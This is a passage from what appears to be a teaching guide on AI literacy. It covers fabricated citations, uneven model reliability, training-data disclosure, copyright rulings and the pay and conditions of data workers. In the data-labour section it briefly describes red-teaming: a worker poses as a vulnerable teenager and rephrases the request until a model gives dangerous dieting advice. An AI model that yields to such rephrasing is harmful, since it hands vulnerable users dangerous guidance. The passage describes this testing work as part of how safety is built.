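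Models are still least reliable on rare facts, as the theory predicts. *GhostCite* (2026) reports that the share of model-generated citations that were invented rose with the claimed year of publication, from about 28% for 2000 to almost 99% for 2025. The newest papers had appeared rarely or not at all in the models' training text. When the models were run again, they most reliably repeated citations to famous papers. Research essays often need obscure and recent facts, and the more obscure or recent a fact is, the less students should trust a model's unaided answer. They can use this rule of thumb even when the exact rates have changed.

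### Why false answers persuade

Readers often judge a writer's knowledge by the writing, because people who don't know a subject tend to be vague, hesitate and get the terms wrong. This doesn't work with a language model. During pretraining it learns grammar and tone far more thoroughly than rare facts, so a false sentence reads as smoothly as a true one. The false sentence may also be more precise. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that guesses will give a date such as 30 September, where a cautious person would say "sometime in autumn".

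Invented citations are convincing for the same reason. Walters and Wilder found that these citations often joined a real author's name to a title that does not exist. In a much larger study, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that when an invented paper was credited to a real person, that person tended to be prominent, with about 69% more publications than authors in comparable real citations. Students can therefore learn almost nothing about whether a paper exists from a familiar name and a plausible title.

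Conversation adds to the effect. ELIZA, the 1960s program that gave the ELIZA effect its name, worked by simple substitution. In an example from Bender's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a user typed "You hate me" and got back "What makes you think I hate you?" Joseph Weizenbaum designed ELIZA to imitate a psychotherapist, who can keep a conversation going without knowing anything about the world. Dingemanse (2026), in *Interactional foundations for critical AI literacies*, compares chatbots to older practices such as divination and horoscopes, in which people also made sense of messages that nobody had written for them. In the case of chatbots, he blames fluency, overconfidence and the back-and-forth of conversation, which he thinks affect researchers as well as the public.

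The words used to describe AI can mislead students about what it can do. *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About AI*, by Emily Bender and Nanna Inie in Tech Policy Press, repeats an old complaint about programmers who name code "UNDERSTAND" and then believe that it understands. The suggested remedy was to rename the code "G0034" and see whether anyone could still be convinced. Students can try this on a company's product announcement by replacing every "thinks" and "knows" with a neutral code and then asking what evidence is left.

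Asking a chatbot to explain its answer is a poor way to check it, although this would be sensible with a human expert. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions that they often got wrong, and the models supported their wrong answers with further false claims. When shown those claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% as mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. The models are old, but it is probably still better to put a doubtful claim to a model in a fresh conversation than to ask for its reasons in the same one.

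Other models can also help check an argument, within limits. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, the mathematician Idrissi (2026) describes how he gives a promising argument to two or three other models, asks them to find the flaw, and then reads the argument critically himself. Their objections often save him time, but he does not treat their agreement as a vote, because the models' errors are not independent.

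### Why success at one task says little about the next

AI can solve a hard problem and still fail at an easier, related one. People don't expect this, because a student who can solve hard integrals can surely add fractions. Teachers rely on the same expectation whenever they infer a whole term's learning from a two-hour exam.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports how often the company's agents completed research tasks that its own staff gave them. In October 2026 the agents finished, unaided, an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. But the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, though both jobs are routine at the company. Someone who trusted the agents with the serving code because they had monitored training runs well would have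 been disappointed three times out of four. The figures also depend on which tasks the staff chose to hand over, so they don't show which tasks are hardest for AI in general.

Several causes of hallucination also make a model's abilities uneven. A task may depend on rare facts, or on details that the model's input hides, such as single letters. Kalai and colleagues add that models can also fail on questions that look like common ones but differ in an important way, and on problems that no computer can solve quickly, such as breaking strong encryption. Post-training probably widens the differences, because developers can have a model practise millions of times on tasks that a computer can mark, but they have no comparable way to mark an essay on Hegel.

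AI's reliability also varies between academic subjects. Rao and colleagues put expert questions from 32 fields to three models and tested the links in the answers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, 4% of the links in mathematics did not work, compared with 17% in healthcare and medicine, so a nursing student has more reason to distrust its links than a mathematics student does. This supports the argument for teaching limits within each subject. A department can work out roughly what AI does well and badly in its own field. It could collect twenty tasks that its staff consider equally hard, have students predict which ones a current model will fail, and then run them. The wrong predictions would show students where they misjudge the model. The next year's class can repeat the exercise with a newer model.

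### How search, tools and agents change the errors

Leading chatbots now search the web before answering many questions, so the birthday problem applies to them less directly. They can find facts that appeared once, or never, in their training text, but searching also makes new kinds of mistakes possible.

An AI tool that searches the web may repeat false claims from a bad page, misreport a good one, or cite an address that never existed. Rao and colleagues found that between 3% and 13% of the links that ten models and agents cited had probably been invented, since the links did not work and the Internet Archive had no record of them. Other dead links had once worked, so they were not fabricated. Connecting a model to a database does not fully prevent errors. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that a model can still corrupt a correct record while it processes the search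 results.

*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) separates two kinds of false reference that students need to look for. Some cite papers that do not exist, and others cite real papers but give the wrong authors, year, journal or identifying number. Searching for the title exposes a nonexistent paper, but a student who stops at the first similar result will miss errors in the details.

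Agents that search in many steps produce longer reports with more sources, and readers tend to take a long list of sources as a sign of care. In tests by Rao and colleagues, the two research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for models that made a single search. However, an agent's design mattered more than whether a system was an agent. Google's agent cited about 113 links per question and invented 13.3% of them, or roughly fifteen per report. OpenAI's cited about 41 and invented 3.5%, or between one and two per report. Both agents date from 2025, and current ones may well do better.

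Tools help only if the model uses them properly. When Rao and colleagues gave their link checker to a smaller model, GPT-5-nano, the model called the checker, received the warning and proposed the same bad links again, sometimes for as many as fourteen rounds. Link checkers also cannot establish that a page supports the sentence that cites it. As tools remove the crude errors, the errors that remain are more often of this kind, and finding them requires reading the cited pages.

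### How many of twenty citations should a student check?

A short calculation shows why a low error rate does not make checking unnecessary. Suppose that a chatbot supplies 20 citations for an essay and that each has a 3% chance of being invented, independently of the others. The 3% is an assumption for the sake of the example. It sits at the low end of the range that Rao and colleagues found for links, and links are not quite the same thing as papers. The chance that any one citation is real is 0.97, so the chance that all 20 are real is 0.97 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 0.54. The chance that at least one is invented is

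1 − 0.97^20 ≈ 0.46

or 46%. A source that is right 97% of the time gives this student little better than an even chance of a clean bibliography. At 13%, the top of the range, the chance of at least one invention is 94%. At half of one percent it is still about 10%.

Spot checks are not a reliable way to find an invented reference. If one of the 20 is invented and the student checks five at random, the student will miss it three times out of four. Sampling is a good way to estimate how reliable a tool is, and Gogovi's course at Lehigh uses it for that with tools that can read the papers they describe. Looking up all 20 titles takes perhaps half an hour, so the student should do that, confirm the authors and year, and then open each paper to see whether it supports the claim. The last step takes the most time, but a student who has read the sources for the essay has already done it.

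The assumption of independence is wrong, and the reason is worth a few minutes in class. Invented citations cluster in obscure topics and recent years. If they clustered completely, so that a list was either all real or all invented, the chance of any invention would be just 3%, and checking one citation would show which kind of list it was. The evidence from published research is closer to the scattered case. Zhao and colleagues searched for the titles of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and measured how far the share they could not find had risen above its level before chatbots. They estimate that about 147,000 invented citations entered the four collections they studied in 2025. Few papers had many invented citations, and far more had one or two among many real ones, where a reader skimming the list would miss them.

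Nobody further along can be relied on to catch them. By the same estimates, 79% of the invented citations sent to the preprint server arXiv got past its moderators. When Zhao and colleagues followed biology preprints into journals, 85% of the invented references were still there after peer review. (How well students do at catching such errors, and whether teaching improves it, is a matter for experiments.)

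### Is a chatbot a "stochastic parrot"?

Many courses explain this with the phrase "stochastic parrot", from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. They described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to how likely they are to occur together and without reference to meaning. Goodlad and Stoerger use the phrase "stochastic parrot" to explain why chatbots have no means of ensuring that their output is true.

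Comparing a language model to a parrot is a good way to teach students that nothing in text prediction guarantees truth. The image is memorable and needs no mathematics. Goodlad and Stoerger give the example of Google's AI summaries, which in 2024 described Barack Obama as the first Muslim president of the United States, probably because conspiracy theories making that claim are common online.

It is a much worse guide to what models can do. In a lecture at Harvey Mudd College, Bender told students that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared it to a Magic 8 ball, a toy that gives random answers, according to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*. Two mathematical results from 2026 test that claim. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, according to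 the company's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. Both proofs are in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified the Riemann proof the next day, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

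Chance cannot account for this. If each step of a thousand-step argument had a 99% chance of being right, the whole argument would be right about once in 23,000 attempts, and the Riemann proof ran to 17 million lines. The proof checker helped by rejecting bad steps, but the model still had to propose the right ones often enough for the search to end. Random guesses fed to the same checker would not have finished by now. Kalai and colleagues make a related point about the phrase "next-word prediction", which is that people also produce one word at a time, and that alone does not limit what they can say.

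In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) object to OpenAI's release in October of 722 AI-written manuscripts offering full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. They have argued since 1979 that a proof becomes knowledge only when people have read, criticised and absorbed it, and they think large numbers of unreadable proofs will use up the attention this requires. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error. The objection is serious, but it concerns what mathematicians gain from a correct proof, whereas the parrot account gave students no reason to expect AI to produce correct proofs at all.

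Bender restated her position in the 2026 encyclopedia article that also describes ELIZA. She argues that companies infer general abilities from scores on a limited set of tests, without a theory of how the system produces the right answers. In her account, the system models how word forms are distributed in text and repeatedly outputs likely next words, and the people testing it interpret the result as reasoning. She wrote this in January, before the autumn's proofs, so she was not responding to them. Her caution about tests holds up well, and the gap between 79% and 25% in OpenAI's own figures illustrates it. Her account of interpretation is less help with a proof in Lean, because the proof is valid whether or not anyone reads meaning into it.

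People use the phrase "stochastic parrots" to make different claims. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* argues that the critique is refuted on some readings and valid on others, and survives because nobody defined it clearly. Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, used updates that Bender and Mitchell had each published that year to go through the 2021 passage line by line. He settled on the modest claim that these systems produce fluent text without informed intention or accountability. On his reading, a chatbot that looks up a timetable can correctly report that a train has left, which makes it more useful but doesn't give it any intention to tell the passenger something. He still finds it hard to accept the passage's claim that the text is not grounded in any model of the reader's state of mind, since a whole industry adjusts the output to suit an imagined reader.

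The phrase is therefore more useful in class as a set of claims to examine than as an explanation. Students can ask what would count against each claim. The claim that predicting text does not guarantee truth is well supported, and students can confirm it by asking a model about an obscure person. The claim that correct answers are accidents is false. A third claim is that the text has no meaning apart from what readers bring to it. No proof or test score is likely to settle this, and students may get further with it in a philosophy seminar than in a computing lab.

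## What should students learn about where training data comes from?

Language models are least reliable on facts that were rare in their training text, so learning what that text contained can help students see where a chatbot is weak. Students may also care who wrote the text, since most of the writers never agreed to its use.

Until 2026, instructors could tell students very little about the data used to train the leading models. European law now requires developers to publish a summary of that data, on a standard form, for each general-purpose model they offer in the EU. Three of these summaries are useful to compare: OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, and the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for Apertus 1.5,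 whose makers also publish its training data. Because the questions are the same, students can easily see which ones a company avoided.

### From the web into the model

Most training text starts on the web, and much of it comes through Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies billions of web pages and lets anyone download them. OpenAI and Anthropic name it as a source. They also run their own crawlers, programs called GPTBot and ClaudeBot that visit websites and copy what they find. A site's owner can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away. OpenAI says it designed GPTBot to respect such requests, and Anthropic says ClaudeBot respects them "where appropriate", without explaining when that is.

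Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists the websites it copied. When asked for the most relevant ones, OpenAI describes types of site, such as patent repositories and document-sharing services, while Anthropic mentions "math sites" and addresses ending in .com, .org and .net. OpenAI dates its crawled material from about March 2013 to May 2026. OpenAI was founded in December 2015, so someone else must have collected the earliest pages, but the company does not say who.

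Developers obtain books by buying and scanning them, licensing them, or downloading pirated copies. The public learned about this mostly from lawsuits. Anthropic bought printed books, scanned them and destroyed the originals, according to *Anthropic’s Landmark Copyright Settlement* (2025), an account by the law firm Ropes & Gray of the authors' case against the company. The authors also accused Anthropic of using over seven million digital copies from pirate sites such as Library Genesis. In its form, Anthropic covers its printed sources in one sentence, stating that a portion of the data comes from "acquired physical texts". OpenAI does not use the word "book" in its form.

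Code comes largely from public repositories, where programmers share their work under licences that often require credit. Anthropic names GitHub, the largest of these sites, while OpenAI mentions only "source code". The Swiss institute left out anything whose licence forbids commercial use or requires others to share their own work on the same terms.

Companies also pay for archives that are not on the open web. Anthropic reports that it has commercial licences for text and images. Asked whether it has such licences, OpenAI ticked "other" rather than "yes" or "no", and explained that it has "broad partnerships" that may include access to archives. Neither company names a partner or a price on the form, although some publishers have announced their deals themselves.

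AI models and people paid by developers write a growing part of the data. OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, among other models, to produce examples for GPT-6 Astra, particularly in languages and tasks where other material is scarce. Using model-written data makes provenance harder to trace. Suppose an older model learned organic chemistry partly from one textbook and then wrote a thousand exercises for its successor. The textbook would have influenced the new model even if nobody put it in the new training data.

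Developers then discard much of the collection. They remove duplicates, because a model trained on the same page hundreds of times is more likely to memorise it, and they filter out spam, personal details and abusive text. The Swiss institute publishes the programs it used for this. OpenAI names similar filters but does not disclose their rules, how much they removed, or the proportions of each kind of data that remained.

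After filtering, the training data for Apertus 1.5 still contained 17 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. A person reading English at 250 words a minute, without sleeping, would need almost 100,000 years to read them all, so even the people who assemble such a collection know it only through samples and statistics.

### What students can look up

The European rules are meant to help people, especially copyright holders, exercise their legal rights. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must describe each type of source and list the top 10% of the domains they scraped. Small and medium-sized companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The Commission accepted less detail about some sources to protect trade secrets. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to comply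 for older ones. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce it with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Companies were slow to comply. In January 2026, an exhaustive search by Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz found only five summaries (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). In March, OpenAI, Google and xAI had still published none, according to the Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. By early December there were 80 summaries, and another 46 models apparently needed one but had none, according to the AI Accountability Lab's website *GPAI Training Transparency*. Researchers at Trinity College Dublin use the site to grade each summary for transparency and usefulness.

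Most of the grades are poor. Of the 64 summaries graded so far, 11 earned a B+ or better for usefulness, and none of those came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or Microsoft. GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Claude Opus 5 a C and a D+, and Apertus 1.5 a B+ and an A+. The researchers devised the scoring, and the AI Office, which is investigating compliance, may judge the forms differently. But it is easy to confirm the finding in AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, which is the information an author would need most.

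The form allows quite vague answers. Its largest size category for text is "more than 10 trillion tokens", so Apertus 1.5, with 17 trillion, falls in the same category as a model with 100 trillion would. Maynard compared several summaries in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* and found that the size categories often group very different models together, but the questions about sources do reveal differences between companies.

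Students can learn much more from open models. The Swiss institute names its large datasets and links to them, so a student can open one and read the text the model was trained on. Its disclosure is also incomplete, since it ticks "yes" for machine-made text but adds no details. The European Open Source AI Index (2025) records which parts of a model, including its data, the makers have released. Common Crawl's public index shows whether and when it copied a particular web page. OLMoTrace, a tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 for its own open models, highlights passages in an answer that match the training text word for word and displays the documents they appear in. A match shows that the passage was in the training data, but not that the document led to the answer.

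### What the courts have decided

In the United States, the main legal question is whether training counts as fair use, which allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission. Judges consider the purpose of the use, the kind of work, how much of it was used, and the effect on the market for the original. No American appeals court has yet decided how fair use applies to training a chatbot.

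In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled on whether training AI on copyrighted books is fair use. In the case against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup called the use of books to train Claude "exceedingly transformative" and therefore fair, in a passage the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. Alsup also accepted buying and scanning printed books, but not downloading pirated copies to build a permanent library. Days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had not produced evidence of harm to their market, but he warned that such copying will often be illegal.

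Anthropic settled the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, and the court gave final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). The company paid because of how it had obtained the books. The judge had already found the training itself lawful, though students could easily mistake the settlement for a ruling that training on books is theft. The settlement also covers only past conduct. As the law firm Banner Witcoff's *Biggest Public Copyright Settlement in History* points out, Anthropic could go on buying whole libraries and training on them without asking the authors.

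The first appellate ruling on AI training and fair use, issued on 29 September 2026, went against the AI company. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that has since closed, had built a legal search tool using material derived from Westlaw's headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Westlaw's editors write. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reports that the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld a decision for Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters. The trial judge had found that ROSS infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes, according to the ABA Journal.

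The ruling's importance for chatbots is uncertain. ROSS used Westlaw's material to compete with Westlaw. The court stressed that ROSS's tool was not generative AI, but lawyers expect to test the court's reasoning in other cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The ruling binds federal courts in only a few eastern states, and most of the large cases are in California and New York. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, gives the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges misapplied the rule that nobody can own the wording of an idea when there are very few ways to express it. Authors Alliance is a group of authors who favour broad fair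 use, so students should not assume that all writers are on the same side.

The combined lawsuits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft could have a larger effect because they concern ChatGPT itself. They were still pending in November 2026, according to another Authors Alliance article, *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*. The law differs between countries. In the EU, a company may generally copy works it can lawfully access to analyse them by computer, unless the copyright owner has opted out, so disputes there depend more on whether the company respected that choice.

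### What is lawful and what is fair

Companies can treat people badly without breaking the law. Under Alsup's ruling, a company may buy a second-hand novel, scan it and train a model on it without paying the novelist. Another novelist, whose book the company took from a pirate site, may get a share of the settlement, even though the model learned the same kind of thing from both books.

Goodlad and Stoerger object that developers train on other people's work "without credit, consent or compensation". These are separate complaints, and fixing one may not fix the others. A licence fee goes to whoever owns the text, who may not be the person who wrote it. When Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, Reddit stood to gain, not the users. An opt-out lets website owners refuse, but silence counts as consent, and it does not help an author whose article has spread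 to other sites. Credit is the hardest to provide, because each answer depends slightly on an enormous number of documents.

Citing a chatbot is no substitute for citing the source of a claim because, as Goodlad and Stoerger point out, the chatbot's own sources are undocumented. The exception is when the chatbot searched the web and gave links that support what it wrote.

Developers reply that their systems study existing work to learn how to create something new, an argument summarised in Claims Journal's *Thomson Reuters Wins AI Copyright ‘Fair Use’ Ruling Against One-Time Competitor* (2025). People learn in the same way, and a novelist owes nothing to the writers she has read. This is a good reason not to treat all learning from a text as theft, but a less convincing reason to pay nobody. No human reader can absorb millions of books and then write for hundreds of millions of customers,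 some of whom would otherwise have hired one of the authors.

Models also sometimes memorise whole pages, which human readers rarely do. Developers can reduce this. The Swiss institute's training software skipped about one token in fifty when adjusting the model, so the model never learned to predict those tokens. As a result, it tends to depart from the original text in any long passage it might otherwise have recited.

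Another argument is that nobody could ask permission from everyone who has written on the web. Apertus partly answers this, since its makers honoured opt-outs and still produced a working model. It is less capable than GPT-6 Astra, but its makers also had far less money, so the comparison doesn't show how much capability they lost by honouring opt-outs. ROSS went further and told the appeals court that fair use in AI training was "paramount" to national security, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026). Even if that were true, it would only justify letting companies use the material, and a government could still make them pay for it.

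### How data choices produce bias and gaps between languages

A model can only learn from text that people have written and developers have kept. English dominates the web, so training data with the same mix of languages gives speakers of other languages a worse product. The Swiss institute included more than 1,000 languages but kept the amount of text in each in proportion to its share of the web, so a language with a few thousand pages is included but barely represented. OpenAI reports "strong English coverage" and "substantial representation" of other languages but gives no figures.

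Filters can add to the imbalance. If a developer trains a filter to prefer pages that resemble textbooks, it will tend to keep formal prose and discard dialect and slang, even though nobody meant to exclude the people who write that way. Prejudice in the text that remains can also pass into the model. Goodlad and Stoerger cite a 2024 study by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, who found that language models hold stereotypes about speakers of African American English as negative as any that researchers had recorded among people before the civil rights movement. When a developer does not document its data, outsiders can measure such a bias but cannot find out which texts or filters produced it. (Students can see the basic effect for themselves by training a small model on lopsided examples, which some teaching tools let them do in a browser.)

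Even a choice that most people would call ethical can affect languages unequally. For the first version of Apertus, the developers removed text from every site that had asked AI crawlers to stay away, including copies made years before the request. This removed 8% of the English data but 4% of the data in other languages, according to CSCS (2026), the Swiss supercomputing centre. About 40% of that model's data was not in English, according to swiss.tech's *Switzerland launches its first open and transparent AI model*. If a collection starts at 40% and loses text at those rates, the non-English share rises to

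(0.40 × 0.96) / (0.40 × 0.96 + 0.60 × 0.92) ≈ 0.41

or 41%. The balance between languages hardly moves. What disappears within a language may matter more, because the sites that opt out are probably not a random sample. News publishers have more reason to do so than people with a fringe theory to promote. Students who support opt-outs should consider that respecting them could leave a model with less good journalism, and students who oppose them should consider whose journalism it is.

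### What happens to students' own chats

Students supply training data too. MIT's committee warns that AI services often allow training on users' chats by default, though most let users opt out. OpenAI may train on the conversations of individuals who use ChatGPT, depending on their settings. A student could misread OpenAI's form for GPT-6 Astra by stopping at the first box, where the company ticked "no" when asked whether it had used people's interactions with the model. It then ticked "yes" for interactions with its other products and services, and it lists ChatGPT as one of them.

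In ChatGPT the setting is in the data controls, labelled "Improve the model for everyone". Anthropic trains on the chats of users who choose to allow it. It may also use a chat when a user sends feedback, for instance by pressing thumbs-down, so students who want to keep a conversation private should not rate it. Google may train on Gemini conversations unless the user turns off the app's activity setting, and human reviewers may read some of them, according to ConductAtlas' *Google Gemini · Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, a review of the company's terms. By default Google keeps the conversations for up to 18 months.

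Opting out of training protects future chats but cannot easily remove an old one from a model that has already trained on it, so this is better taught in the first week of term than the last. The rules can also differ between personal and university accounts, and students often have both, so they should check which one they are using before they paste in anything sensitive. Interview transcripts, patient notes and a classmate's draft deserve particular care, because the company may keep the words of someone who did not choose the account's settings.

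### A classroom exercise on provenance

A class could spend an hour trying to find out whether the training data for GPT-6 Astra and Apertus 1.5 includes articles from its student newspaper. Students would work in pairs and follow four steps.

1. Add "/robots.txt" to the newspaper's web address and see whether the site asks GPTBot or other AI crawlers to stay away.
2. Look up the address in Common Crawl's index and note the dates on which it copied the site.
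3. Read the two companies' forms. For Apertus, also search the published datasets and the list of sites that its makers blocked.
4. Answer "yes", "no", "probably" or "impossible to tell" for each model, and name the missing fact that would settle the question.

Many pairs will probably find that Common Crawl copied the newspaper, but then get stuck on GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI does not reveal which of Common Crawl's collections it used or what its filters removed. The robots.txt file shows what the newspaper asks for today, which may differ from what it asked for in 2015. Students can get much closer to an answer with Apertus, but searching that much data takes patience, and the instructor should try it beforehand.

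Students can then grade both forms and compare their marks with the AI Accountability Lab's. The lab explains its marks, so the class can argue with its reasons. For example, it gave the form for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, 68% for transparency and 48% for usefulness, and took off points mainly for general descriptions where the form encourages detail. The newspaper's writers are probably still on campus or left recently, so the class can also ask one of them whether she would have agreed to the training and what she would have wanted in return.

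## What should students learn about the people whose work makes AI?

Data workers work for AI companies, usually through a contractor, while the newspaper's writers never did, however a company used their articles. Most courses leave data workers out. Goodlad and Stoerger include them but still rely mainly on news reports from 2023.

### What data workers do

Labelling means attaching a description to data so that a model can learn from it. *New Report by AFP* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces an example from a news agency's investigation, in which workers have to sort and annotate thousands of crime scene images before a system can write autopsy reports. One task might be to outline each wound in a photograph and choose its type from a list.

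Other workers write the answers that developers want a model to imitate. Briefly's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers*, an extract from a magazine article, describes a project in which hundreds of people wrote requests that a chatbot might receive, the ideal response to each, and a detailed checklist of what made it ideal. The checklist for a lease summary might give points for stating the rent and the notice period, and deduct them for any term not in the lease.

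Ranking takes less time. Kirn Gill II, who works on Google products for the contractor Telus, describes the job in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company, and TechEquity, a campaign group. He sees the results of one search from two versions of Google's software side by side, and ranks them by the quality of the pages and how well they meet the user's needs. People who rate chatbots do much the same with two answers to one question.

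Probing, or "red-teaming", means trying to make a model produce output it shouldn't. A worker might pose as a teenager who wants to lose weight dangerously fast, rephrase the request until the model provides dangerous advice, and record the wording that worked.

Screening means reading or watching harmful material to label or remove it. Some people do this for AI developers, who use the labels to train a filter. Others are content moderators, who check what people post on social media. Teachers often treat the two jobs as one, but the best-known lawsuits in Kenya are about Facebook posts, not chatbots. The jobs are connected because developers copy text from social media after moderators have removed the worst of it.

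### From the AI company to the worker

AI companies rarely employ these people themselves. Google, for example, uses a contractor called GlobalLogic, which employs some workers directly and gets others through at least seven staffing firms. Two people can therefore do the same job on different terms. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, the staffing firms often hire workers as temps, who get no paid holidays, or as contractors, who get no paid time off, including sick leave.

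The data supply chain often crosses borders. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that the African Content Moderators Union and a Swiss non-profit traced data from 39 African countries to subcontractors, mostly in the United Arab Emirates, North America and Europe, and then to clients such as Meta, OpenAI and Samsung.

This arrangement hides pay and conditions. An AI company knows what it pays its contractor but doesn't need to ask how much of that reaches the worker. Many workers sign agreements that forbid them to discuss the job. Some don't know who the client is. Nobody told Katya, a writer featured in the magazine article that Briefly excerpts, whose model she was training. Using a contractor also gives the client a legal defence. Meta has argued in Kenya that the moderators who are suing it were never its employees.

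Students can't look up who rated a particular chatbot's answers or what those people earned. Public data is too limited even to count the workforce.

### What data workers earn

The evidence on pay comes from audits and small surveys. Fairwork (2025), an Oxford University project that scores employers, audited Sama, a labelling company with offices in Kenya and Uganda. *Life After Meta* (2026) reports a survey by WageIndicator, a wage-research organisation, and the Data Labelers Association, a Kenyan workers' group. *Reflection AI* (2025), an article by Fairwork researchers about teaching, repeats the results of an older worldwide survey of people who do small tasks online.

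| Source | Who and when | Pay | Unpaid time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwork | Sama, 32 workers interviewed, scored October 2025 | Minimum of $238 a month in Kenya | Workers reported unpaid meetings and corrections; Sama then changed its rules |
| WageIndicator | 57 data workers in Kenya, 2026 | About $200 a month from the main employer or platform | 20 hours a month on average for women |
| AWU-CWA and TechEquity | 160 data workers in the United States, April to July 2025 | Median of $15 an hour | 66% wait at least three hours a week for tasks; 30% are paid for waiting |
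| *Reflection AI* | Online workers worldwide, 2023 | $2.15 an hour on average | 8.5 hours a week |

To compare these figures, students need to convert them to hourly rates. Assuming a 45-hour week, Sama's Kenyan minimum comes to about $1.22 an hour, less than a tenth of the American median. Unpaid time lowers the real rate. The typical American in the survey was paid $15 an hour for 29 hours a week, or $435. If she also spent eight unpaid hours a week waiting for tasks, she earned $11.76 an hour. About a quarter of respondents waited at least that long.

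None of these samples is representative. AWU-CWA and TechEquity recruited through social media and worker networks, which probably overrepresented people with complaints. WageIndicator ran its survey during mass layoffs. Sama refused Fairwork access to its offices and permission for a company-wide survey, so Fairwork found its interviewees through unions, researchers and a public call.

The data company Scale AI published a survey by Oxford Economics (2025) of 914 Americans who work on its platform. Of these, 84% had a degree, 93% said that setting their own hours had drawn them to the work, and 87% used the money for living costs. Unlike the union's sample, this one probably overrepresents satisfied workers, because people who had given up on the platform were less likely to answer. Even so, the union's respondents also valued the flexible hours, particularly those whose illnesses or disabilities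 ruled out other jobs.

### Psychological harm

Most of the evidence on psychological harm is testimony. In 2023, Sama's workers told Fairwork about heavy strain and long hours, and Fairwork saw a risk of secondary traumatic stress, which people can develop from repeated exposure to other people's suffering. In the 2026 Kenyan survey, six in ten respondents said their work was mentally exhausting. An image annotator whom Fairwork calls Faith said that when she finished work her brain felt "locked in a tiny container".

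Exhaustion and trauma need different remedies. Shorter shifts and easier targets might help Faith. Former Facebook moderators say that what they saw has damaged their mental health, and shorter shifts would not undo that. Their accounts are strong evidence that such harm occurs, but weak evidence of how often, because many of them are seeking compensation. A better study would have clinicians examine moderators, including those who have quit, alongside people in similar jobs who never see violent material.

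### Kenya since 2023

In January 2023, TIME magazine revealed that Kenyan workers had earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of child abuse, murder and self-harm for OpenAI. *What Is Critical AI Literacy?*, an essay by a university teacher, retells the story, in which Sama, the contractor, ended the contract eight months early and all four workers TIME interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally. Students should learn this as history, since Sama gave up content moderation in March 2023, though it went on labelling data.

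Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, had already sued Sama and Meta in 2022, and a larger group followed in 2023. They allege forced labour, human trafficking, unlawful dismissal and harm to their mental health. In June 2023 a judge found in an interim ruling that Facebook was the moderators' "true employer", according to *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023) by Foxglove, which supports the workers. Meta appealed, arguing that Kenyan courts had no power over it, and lost in September 2024, AP reported. In April 2026 the court ordered a Meta director and several others to appear for cross-examination, according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). The order was procedural, and the judges had still not heard the allegations.

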